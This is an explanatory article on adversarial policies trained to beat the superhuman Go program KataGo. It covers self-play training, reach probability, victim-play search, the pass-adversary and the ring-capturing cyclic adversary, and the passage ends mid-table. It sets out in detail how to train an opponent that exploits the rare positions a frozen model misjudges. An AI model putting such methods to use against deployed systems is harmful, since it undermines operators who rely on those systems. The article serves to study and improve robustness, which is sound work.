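# Why strong opponents never visit the positions where strong game-playing programs fail

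## Go programs, self-play and the claim about unvisited positions

KataGo is a free program that plays Go, the East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. The computer scientist David Wu published it in 2019, and it typically beats the best human players with ease, according to *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (Scientific American, July 2024). In 2022 researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Yet the program plays Go badly, and one of the researchers, a novice at the game, beat it.

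An adversary is an opponent trained only to beat one fixed program, called the victim, using legal moves. One explanation for the adversary's success against KataGo is that strong players, including KataGo itself, rarely reach the kind of position where KataGo makes mistakes. If such positions don't come up in training games or in matches against strong rivals, nothing corrects those mistakes.

### The rules of Go

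Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Under the scoring that Go programs use, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end. White also gets a bonus of about seven points, called komi, for moving second. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

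Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. Only horizontal and vertical neighbours count. (Players also use the word for several such units lying close together, but capture depends on the strict sense.) The empty points next to a group are its liberties, as the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, and a stone in the corner has two. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, whatever its size. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move.

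A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. Because of this rule, a group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, or alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, and filling the first would be illegal. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and living enemy groups have cut it off, even if its stones stay on the board until the end. Many fights fall between these cases. Two opposing groups, neither with two eyes, may be racing to capture each other, and the number of liberties usually decides which one dies. Sometimes either side would lose its stones by moving first, so neither does, and both groups survive in a standoff called seki.

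A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a large closed ring around enemy stones. The ring shape does not protect the group from capture, so like any other group it needs two eyes or enough liberties to win a capturing race.

The ko rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if that would restore the previous position. Stricter versions, called superko, forbid a return to any earlier whole-board position.

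Go beginners start at about 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. Stronger amateurs then rise from 1 dan to about 7 dan, and professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan. To even out a game, the weaker player may put up to nine extra stones on the board before White's first move. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, while the whole professional scale spans only two or three. A nine-stone handicap is therefore much larger than the gap between the weakest and strongest professionals, and Wang and colleagues judge that a professional who received it would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

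### How an AlphaZero-style program plays and learns

Go has about 10^170 legal positions and around 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no program can work through them all. KataGo handles this with the method introduced by DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The method is still the usual starting point for such work, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for example, builds on it.

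The program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare this to a player's intuition. The tree search resembles a player's attempt to imagine how the game might continue. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position on each pass. A pass starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average evaluation of each move that led there.

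At each branching point the search follows the move c with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's formula as

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total N) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far after that move. P(c) is the probability that the network assigned to the move, N(c) is the number of search passes that have gone through it, and total N is the sum of those counts over all available moves. The second term draws the search towards moves it has rarely tried, but only in proportion to P(c), so the search may never try a move to which the network assigns a tiny probability.

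The number of positions the program examines before a move is its number of visits, and it generally plays the move that received the most visits. More visits make the program stronger, and unlimited visits would make it perfect. With any realistic number, though, most lines of play stop well before the end of the game, and the search relies on the network's estimate of the position where each line stops. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, the same error recurs at the end of many lines.

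The network learns from self-play, that is, from games in which the program takes both sides. It starts from random play. For each recorded position the training data hold the search's distribution of visits over moves, π, and the eventual result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p its vector of move probabilities. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. (KataGo uses a variant with some extra terms.) A better network guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the network. Because both sides are always equally strong, the opposition also gets harder at the pace at which the program improves.

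Wu used several methods to widen the range of moves that KataGo tries. On turns that enter the training data, random noise makes up a quarter of the starting move probabilities, and the search must give some minimum attention to moves that the noise favours. Some games use smaller boards or different rules. Wu also required each new network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before it could take over generating self-play games.

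### Reach, exploitability and non-transitivity

A policy is a rule that gives the move, or the probability of each move, in every position. "Always play rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's network combined with a fixed number of visits is a policy for Go, and changing the number of visits changes the policy.

The reach probability of a position is the chance that it occurs when two given policies play each other. If only one sequence of moves leads to the position, the reach probability is the product of the probabilities of those moves. For example, if player A makes its two moves in the sequence with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and player B makes its two with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the reach probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, or about one game in 110. If several sequences lead to the position, the reach probability is the sum of their probabilities.

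A's moves contribute a factor of 0.1 to the product, and B's moves contribute 0.09. An opponent who always plays B's two moves raises the probability of reaching the position from 0.009 to 0.1, even though A's policy has not changed. No opponent can raise it further, because the remaining factor comes from A's own moves. A mistake in a position that A's policy never enters is therefore harmless. The dangerous mistakes are in positions that A would readily enter if the opponent played the right moves, but that A's usual opponents do not play towards.

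Exploitability measures how much a policy loses to the best possible reply to it, compared with perfect play:

exploitability(A) = (best average score that any opponent can get against A) − (score that perfect play by both sides would give)

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. In Go, nobody can compute the figure exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding the best reply means going through the entire tree of possible games. They instead train an opponent and measure how well it does, which gives a lower bound, since a better opponent might exist. If a trained opponent wins 90% of its games,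 taking each colour equally often, the program being tested falls at least 40 percentage points short of the even score that perfect play would guarantee.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy is to play each move with probability one third. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which gives some reason to hope that a strong self-play program has no large weakness. But the idealised player finds the best of all possible replies at every round, whereas a real program improves its policy only through the games it plays and the searches it runs.

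Non-transitivity is a pattern in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rating cannot represent such a loop because it gives each player a single number. Wang and colleagues look for this pattern deliberately, because an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness rather than being a stronger Go player.

### The claim in four steps

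1. **Skilled players avoid certain positions.** They need not know that they are doing so. It is enough that one side or the other usually has a better move somewhere along the way, so that the reach probability is tiny whenever two strong policies meet. In a comment on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu guessed that large cyclic groups whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games.

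2. **Training therefore gives almost no signal there.** The training loss is an average over recorded positions, so an error in a kind of position counts only as often as that kind occurs. Rarity cannot be the whole story, however. Wu's main training run produced 4.2 million games, perhaps a billion positions, which is nothing beside 10^170, and KataGo handles most unfamiliar positions very well because it generalises from similar ones. The claim has to be that some kinds of position are both rare and different enough for this to fail. Wu argued as much in a later comment, on the post *Beyond the Board*: self-play explores ordinary fights decently, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to cyclic groups. The random noise in training does not obviously help, since it alters single moves, and a large ring takes dozens of moves by both sides.

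3. **Only opponents that play strangely, and are weak overall, find the mistakes.** Moves that steer towards such a position tend to be poor ones against anybody who answers them properly. A player who has to beat many rivals will drop them. An adversary trained against a single victim has no such reason to, and it can end up, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes KataGo's adversaries, far from expert and easy for amateurs to beat. "Only" is the doubtful word here. It is meant to cover the discovery of a mistake, because a strong player who hears about one can presumably learn to use it.

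4. **So selection by skilled rivals leaves the mistakes in place.** Selection here covers Wu's 200-game test, tournaments and ratings, and also the informal scrutiny of people who use the program. A mistake that never comes up in those games cannot change who wins them. KataGo had been a practice partner and analysis tool for professionals and enthusiasts since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses that their adversaries found. Weaknesses that do come up in skilled play have fared differently. One of the team wrote in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that Go programs used to misplay a well-known corner opening called the Flying Dagger, and that developers had since introduced specific countermeasures.

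Each step of the argument can fail even if the previous one holds. Skilled players might avoid a kind of position that the network still judges correctly because of what it learned from other positions. Strong opponents might stumble on the network's mistakes often enough for training to remove them. Alternatively, the network's design may make the correct judgement hard to learn however many examples it gets, in which case the lack of visits to these positions would be at most part of the cause.

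## Working out which positions strong play reaches

The probability of reaching a position is the product of the two players' probabilities of making the moves that lead to it, so either player can bring it close to zero by avoiding their share of those moves. In self-play, one policy chooses the moves for both colours, so a position drops out of the training games once that policy avoids either colour's moves leading to it.

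In the attack on KataGo, the opponent's moves are the unlikely ones. KataGo readily builds the ring when an opponent's moves encourage it, but those moves look terrible. In a sample game on the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary had played so many inferior moves by move 24 that the victim's estimated chance of winning had reached 98%.

### A worked example

Suppose a position requires six odd moves from one player, who chooses each of them 5% of the time, and the other player always gives the replies that fit. The probability of reaching it is then 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million games. At that rate, KataGo's main training run of 4.2 million games would contain an expected 0.07 such games, so probably none. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions in December 2022. If the same share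 of games started from the position in this example, 100 million games would include 80,000 of them, about 50,000 times as many.

The calculation assumes that the chance of each odd move stays at 5% whatever the player did before. This is reasonable if the odd moves come from random noise, since the program draws the noise afresh each time, but it fails if the player has a plan. If the first odd move has a 5% chance and each of the other five then has a 50% chance, the position occurs in about one game in 640. An adversary is the extreme case, making all the odd moves in nearly every game. Even if the moves are independent, the figure rises to about 1,100 in 100 million if they can come in any order, because there are then 720 sequences instead of one. Real opponents don't always give the fitting reply, which lowers the figure.

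### How often vulnerable rings arise

Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in less than 0.1% of games. He bases this partly on professional play, where he says a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news among Go commentators.

Wu's other evidence comes from KataGo's training. When the developers began to start some games from ring positions, the network's predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months and were still improving. Wu puts the share of such games at a few tenths of a percent, which is higher than Wang and colleagues' 0.08%. If rings had already been appearing in a few tenths of a percent of games, the extra games should have made little difference, so Wu concluded that the natural rate had been much lower.

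This estimate is informed but uncertain. Professionals may form rings more or less often than KataGo does in self-play. The added games also begin with the attack already under way, so the network may learn more from each of them than from a game in which a ring happens to form. The 0.1% ceiling would allow up to 4,200 examples in a run of 4.2 million games, so the case that such examples are scarce depends mostly on the training evidence.

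Nobody appears to have published a measured count, although Wu put the data from the main run online. A simple program could find closed rings in game records. Deciding which rings were in danger would be harder, because the natural tool is a strong Go program, and strong Go programs misjudge these positions.

### Why a copy does not expose the mistake

Self-play rarely offers a chance to exploit the network's errors, and the program doesn't take the chance when it comes, because both players use the same network. Suppose Black could lead White into building a ring that Black can capture, but the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. Black's search relies on that evaluation, so it scores the moves towards the ring as bad for Black, and Black plays elsewhere. White is therefore never punished for failing to avoid the ring.

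Even when a ring forms by accident, Black may not capture it. Capturing it means filling the liberties of a group that the network predicts will live, so those moves look wasted. If Black leaves the ring alone and White goes on to win, the training data record a White win from that position, which reinforces the network's mistake.

KataGo's misjudgement is severe enough to make this plausible. In the games that Wang and colleagues' adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A copy of KataGo playing the adversary's side would have rated its chances at under 1% during that time and seen no sign that the plan was working.

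Replacing the copy with a different strong program may not help much. Wu tested ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, three other programs built on AlphaZero's method, and all three misjudged them badly. In a match between KataGo and one of these programs, both would rate the ring as likely to survive. Beating many rivals is therefore weaker evidence of robustness if those rivals all learned in the same way.

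### Beliefs that play never tests

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium can include foolish plans for parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches, because those plans don't affect a player's result.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced perfect equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such plans. It requires the players' policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from a given position, whether or not play reaches that position. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, concluded that this definition had not removed all the difficulties and proposed a new one. The new definition assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, so that every move has at least some small probability, and keeps only the equilibria that remain as the probability of mistakes shrinks towards zero. Since every position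 can now occur, a foolish plan for any of them lowers the player's expected payoff.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes what can happen when nothing forces players into the unreached parts of the game. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about the opponents, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about the rest of the game may be wrong, and the players never see anything that contradicts those beliefs, however often they repeat the game. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that the errors can persist even if the players observe how every game ends.

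A much simplified version of the ring attack fits the definition. Black can play normally, which gives each side a 50% chance of winning, or try to build the ring. White has a defence that always beats the ring, but White's policy doesn't include it, so White would always lose to the ring. Black believes that White would find the defence and therefore plays normally. Because Black never tries the ring, neither player can learn from the game records that White's policy has this flaw.

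Reasoning about what White wants would not correct Black's mistaken belief. In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine proposed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict replies. This version still allows Black's belief. White wants to win and has a winning defence, so a sensible Black would expect White to use it, and that expectation keeps the mistake hidden.

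The example is not a Nash equilibrium, however, because Black could go from a 50% chance of winning to certain victory by switching to the ring plan. In an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, White's policy guarantees at least the result of perfect play against every policy Black could adopt, including absurd ones that Black never tries. If one of them did better for Black, Black would gain by switching to it, and the pair of policies would not be an equilibrium.

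White can hold Black to 50% without always playing the best answer, as long as White finds the defence at least half the time. Selten's perfect equilibrium, however, requires White to take the full win.

The gap in KataGo's play therefore comes from finite training, and equilibrium play would not permit it. In theory, a player prepares for the consequences of a mistake however unlikely it is, because the theory assumes that players calculate their best replies exactly. But a program learns from the games it actually plays, and a probability of 1.6 in 100 million gives it nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and correct the weaknesses that are easy to discover, which would leave the ones that are hard to find.

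The example also shows why match results alone can't settle the question. If White knew the defence, Black would still play normally and the results would still be even, so the games would look the same whether or not White's policy had the hole. Levine and Fudenberg stated a theorem giving conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must produce an outcome that some Nash equilibrium also produces. Kamada (2010) disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Even when the outcomes agree, the policies that produce them can be very different.

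### How KataGo widens its training

KataGo's developers did not rely on self-play from the empty board alone. Wu describes several ways of adding variety in the main run:

| Method | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Random opening | Every game | The program plays the first moves straight from the network's probabilities, without search. On a full-size board this lasts 14 moves on average. |
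| Unusual komi | 5% of games | Komi varies with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 1. |
| Handicap | 5% of games | Black gets up to three extra moves at the start on a full-size board. |
| Strange early move | 5% of games | The program picks 3 to 10 moves at random, evaluates each once and plays the best. |
| Alternative move | 2.5% of positions | The program tries a different move and searches the resulting position, usually without playing on. |

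Wu said he wanted to train KataGo on unusual rules and on positions in which both sides had played badly, so that it would be more useful for analysing amateur games. He thought most of these settings had only a limited effect on its strength.

Most of this variety comes early in the game, or lasts for only a move or two. After the opening, the program chooses among moves in proportion to

(number of visits)^(1/T)

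where the "temperature" T starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.2. Suppose the favourite move has 60% of the visits and an odd move has 5%. At T = 0.8 the program plays the odd move about 4% as often as the favourite. At T = 0.2 it does so about four times for every million. Later in a game, then, a 5% chance for each odd move is far too generous.

KataGo adds random noise to its search only on the quarter of its turns when it carries out a full search. On the rest, it uses a quick search without noise, to play as well as it can. The chance that six given turns all have noise is therefore about one in 4,000, and the chance that the noise also favours the right move each time is lower still.

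Wu had also noticed that a good move suggested by the noise might look bad at first, so that the search dropped it too soon. He therefore set a minimum number of visits for any such move that the search has tried at all:

minimum visits = √(2 × P × total visits)

where P is the move's probability after adding the noise. With 1,000 visits in total and P = 0.05, the move gets at least ten. Ten visits can reveal a strong continuation a few moves ahead. They are unlikely to reveal a capture dozens of moves away, especially if the network misjudges every position along the route. And unless the search comes to like the move, KataGo removes the forced visits before training, so the network does not learn to play it.

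A known weakness can be addressed more directly. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, Wu, posting as lightvector (2021), asked users to send him examples of corner openings that the program misjudged. About once a month he added game records to the training process, and KataGo started self-play games from positions in them. He suggested looking for good moves that the program took unusually long to find, especially those that the network alone gave a probability below 5%, or ideally below 2%.

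The trading firm Jane Street, where Wu worked, used the same approach in a special training run on a single hard Go problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists unusual shapes and large-scale fights as known weaknesses of modern programs. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, developers were still training on particular blind spots in 2025. This kind of repair works, but a person has to notice the weakness first.

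### Starting games from stored positions

Other researchers have tried to choose starting positions automatically. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero always starts from the game's initial position and picks moves at random only for the first few turns. In their Connect Four experiments, the curve showing the number of distinct positions at each depth bent sharply downwards at move ten, where the random choice stopped.

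The Go-Exploit method stores positions in an archive and starts some self-play games from a randomly chosen archived position. One version stores positions from the games, and another stores positions that the search examined but that may never have occurred in play.

Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero in both Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go. A third of the way through training on 9-by-9 Go, its variants won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero. By the end they won 64% to 67%, and the two methods did about equally well against a fixed reference opponent. Go-Exploit also predicted game results more accurately, even for games starting from the empty board. In Connect Four, Trudeau and Bowling also tested KataGo's ways of varying the start of a game, which improved on AlphaZero only marginally.

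An archive can make odd positions easier to reach. A game might start from a position stored after one odd move and add a second, and a later game might add a third, so no single game has to contain all six odd moves. But this works only if the program happens to draw the right position each time, and frequently visited positions fill more of the archive. It also works only in the version that stores positions from the program's own games, because in the version that stores positions from the search, the games that fill the archive always begin from the empty board.

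Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, try to pick the positions from which there is most to learn. They give each position a score called regret, which measures how far the program's evaluations were from the final result during the rest of the game:

regret(t) = (1 / (T − t)) × sum, from move t to the last move T, of (evaluation − result)²

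The program keeps a small store of high-regret positions and starts about half of its games from them. One test began with a well-trained 9-by-9 program that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After further training with the new method it won 78.2%, while further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no real difference. The average regret of the stored 9-by-9 positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left it, so the program was correcting many of the mistakes it replayed.

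Regret is a promising signal, but it depends on self-play exposing the mistake at least once. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe and neither attacks it, the result may match that evaluation, and the regret will be low. If one copy captures the ring by accident, the regret should be high and the method would return to that position repeatedly, so it could make much better use of a rare discovery.

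Both groups measured how well their programs played against other programs on small boards. Neither group trained an adversary against its finished program, so the results don't show whether the programs had become harder to exploit.

### The spinning-top argument

A more optimistic view is that rock-paper-scissors loops become less important as players improve. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture all the policies for a game as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of non-transitivity at that level of skill. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in loops, and narrow near perfect play. If superhuman programs are near the narrow tip, a program that beats strong rivals should have few bad matchups left.

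The argument includes a proof that long loops exist. Two Go players could identify themselves by a code in their early moves, then win or resign according to a table agreed in advance. Each player can send about 1,000 bits on half a board, enough for a loop of at least 2^1000 policies. These policies are artificial and weak. The loop shows that the middle of the spinning top is very wide, but the narrow tip is a hypothesis that needs evidence from actual players.

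To get that evidence, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs. They calculated the equilibrium mixture over all these players and put every player in the mixture into the first cluster. They then removed that cluster and repeated the process on the remaining players. A large cluster indicates a lot of non-transitivity. The clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller among the weakest and strongest players. But their Go board was only 3-by-3, which is too small for a large ring.

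Human games show a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021), which draws on more than a billion online games, reports that non-transitivity peaked at the most common ratings, roughly 1300 to 1700, and declined among stronger players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but also gives an example of a loop among successive training versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

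Wang and colleagues raise their Go results as an objection. Their adversary beats KataGo, a superhuman program, but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a loop.

A single adversary can change which players Czarnecki and colleagues' clustering method puts in the first cluster. Suppose that KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats an adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time. The equilibrium mixture then uses KataGo and the adversary about 34% of the time each and the amateur about 32%, so all three are in the first cluster. Without the adversary, that cluster would contain only KataGo.

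The measured shape therefore depends on which players are sampled. Search programs with different settings all try to play well against anybody, as do most people on a chess server, and none of them has trained solely to beat one strong opponent. Such samples can show that ordinary strong players rarely form loops with one another, but they can't rule out a specialist that beats one of them.

The hypothesis can still hold despite the objection if the narrow tip refers to play that is very close to perfect. No opponent can do better against a perfect policy than perfect play would, so a loop like KataGo's cannot occur there. But then KataGo is further from the tip than one would infer from its record against people and other programs, and winning more games against them would not be a way to measure how far.

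Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that a learning algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents might find policies that beat them but are otherwise very weak. They pointed to exploits that human players had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and argued that loops may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

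## Training an opponent against a fixed program

Copies of KataGo do not use the ring attack on each other, because the network they share rates it as losing. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an opponent with its own network, which learned only from games against KataGo. They took the idea from an earlier attack on simulated robots.

### The attack on simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for opponents that could beat programs controlling jointed figures in a physics simulator. The games included sumo wrestling, a football penalty and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Another team had trained the programs by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, pitting each one against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

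Gleave and colleagues froze one program, so that it stopped learning, and trained an adversary against it. Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. In the original game, the next state depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b:

next state = T(s, a, b)

where T stands for the rules of the simulation. If b always comes from the same policy, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, and only a is left to choose. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward for winning, can then look for a policy that beats the victim. The target also stays still, whereas in self-play the opponent changes as the program learns. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining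 cannot introduce new faults.

The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what their victims had needed. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of rounds, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out how the adversary won, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by giving the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of the time, up from 47% when it could see. So the adversary was winning through the effect of its posture on the runner's network.

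Odd behaviour alone usually didn't beat the victims. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of rounds in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, though they won 30% to 50% of penalties. Most unfamiliar situations did the victims little harm, and opponents needed training to find the harmful ones.

The attack also worked better against some victims than others. In sumo a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

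These robots were well below human skill, and small changes to their movements could make them fall. KataGo was a harder target because it is superhuman, chooses among distinct moves and searches ahead before each one.

### Victim-play against KataGo

Wang and colleagues' attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the network's parameters. That is more access than Gleave and colleagues needed for the robot attack, which used only the victim's actions. But anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

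The adversary plays every training game against KataGo, which does not change during training, and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn. The researchers call this victim-play. They left out KataGo's turns because they wanted an opponent that exploits KataGo, and training on KataGo's moves would have taught the adversary to imitate it.

Victim-play avoids the obstacle that keeps self-play from exposing the mistake. When the adversary captures a ring, the training data record a win for the adversary, so its network learns to rate the positions that led there as good, regardless of how KataGo's network rates them.

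The tree search also had to change. An ordinary search uses the searching program's own network for both sides. Suppose the adversary is considering a move that threatens a large group, and KataGo can save the group with exactly one reply. If the adversary's network predicts that reply, the search scores the threat as worthless. But if KataGo's network gives the reply a probability of 2%, the threat succeeds 98% of the time against KataGo playing without search.

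On KataGo's turns in the tree, Wang and colleagues' adversarial search draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. On the adversary's turns, it uses the usual scoring formula, except that the counts and averages omit positions in which KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

This model of KataGo is accurate only when KataGo does not search. With thousands of visits, KataGo will sometimes find a reply that its network alone rates at 2%. A more accurate model runs KataGo's search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits facing KataGo with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million simulated visits per move. The researchers therefore trained with the simpler model.

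The adversary lost some games because of the shortcut. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, five of them after reaching a winning position. When the researchers went back to those five positions and simulated KataGo's search, the adversary found the right move in all of them. Ten simulated visits were enough in one or two cases, but the hardest required 100,000.

### A random start and a curriculum

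The researchers started the adversary's network with random parameters. The rules they had set themselves did not allow them to copy KataGo's parameters. They also expected a random start to encourage exploration, so that training would find weaknesses in KataGo instead of just producing a stronger Go player. A copy of KataGo would have started out misjudging rings in the same way.

Gleave and colleagues had given a related reason. Self-play can settle at a point where neither side gains from any small change to its policy, even though a very different policy would win easily. An adversary that starts at that point can't improve gradually. Starting from random play probably puts it somewhere else.

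A random network loses almost every game against a strong program, so it learns very little from the results. KataGo's training method helps because it includes extra tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game. The network can learn from these tasks even when it loses.

Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. They could do this because KataGo's developers had published checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals during training. In the longer of the two main runs, the adversary first played ten earlier checkpoints without search, starting with one whose network was as small as the adversary's. It then played the strongest confidently rated network, with that network's visits rising in steps from one to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next opponent when it won more than half of its games, or more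 than 75% once the strongest network began to search.

The adversary's network stayed small throughout, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that the strongest KataGo network uses to evaluate a position. The researchers tracked computation alongside the win rate because otherwise somebody could "attack" KataGo simply by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply.

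Timbers and colleagues, working at about the same time, trained an adversary with a similar search and also raised their victim's visits step by step. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody had tested the replica against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

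### The pass-adversary

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat.

This pass-adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board, but leaves some weak stones scattered there. The adversary then passes. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes too, which ends the game. The computer scoring rules count an empty area for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. KataGo's huge area also borders the adversary's stray stones, so the empty points there count for nobody, and the adversary wins with its corner.

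KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. After its last move, it predicted a win by 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary predicted its own win rate almost exactly, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions correctly.

A script that placed stones at random was enough to trigger the weakness. It won every game against a KataGo checkpoint that was about a quarter of the way through training and played without search.

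Commenters on the online post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* objected that this attack exploited a scoring rule. Two people in the same game would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them and award KataGo the win. The commenters said KataGo is mainly meant for human players, so passing at that moment was reasonable and even desirable.

One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and that its network receives the current rules as an input. KataGo would not have won under any of the area-scoring rules it has ever supported. Under those rules, a stray stone counts as dead only if it could not survive even with unlimited free moves. KataGo also has an optional setting that makes it pass more readily against people, and the researchers had switched it off.

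A critic accepted most of this but answered that such positions might be too rare in KataGo's training for the network to have learned the danger, which is also the explanation for the ring. The critic added that hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search. This objection about search limits the result more than the argument about rules does. When KataGo used 8 visits, the pass-adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search. When KataGo used 32 visits, the pass-adversary could no longer exploit it.

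The researchers then blocked early passing and trained again. The altered KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own permanently safe territory. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the team's website, they did this to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The altered program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 46% of its games against it at 2,048 visits. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the altered program, which confirmed that it had won earlier because KataGo passed early.

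The patch introduced a new weakness, because the patched program often could not pass in a seki, where whichever side moves first loses its stones and passing may be the right move. In one run, the researchers started the adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of a random network, and it learned to set up such sekis. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original. Beating the patched program was therefore not enough to show a flaw in the original, so the researchers tested their next adversary against both versions.

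### The cyclic adversary

The next adversary won by capturing rings. Wang and colleagues call it the cyclic adversary, and it used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
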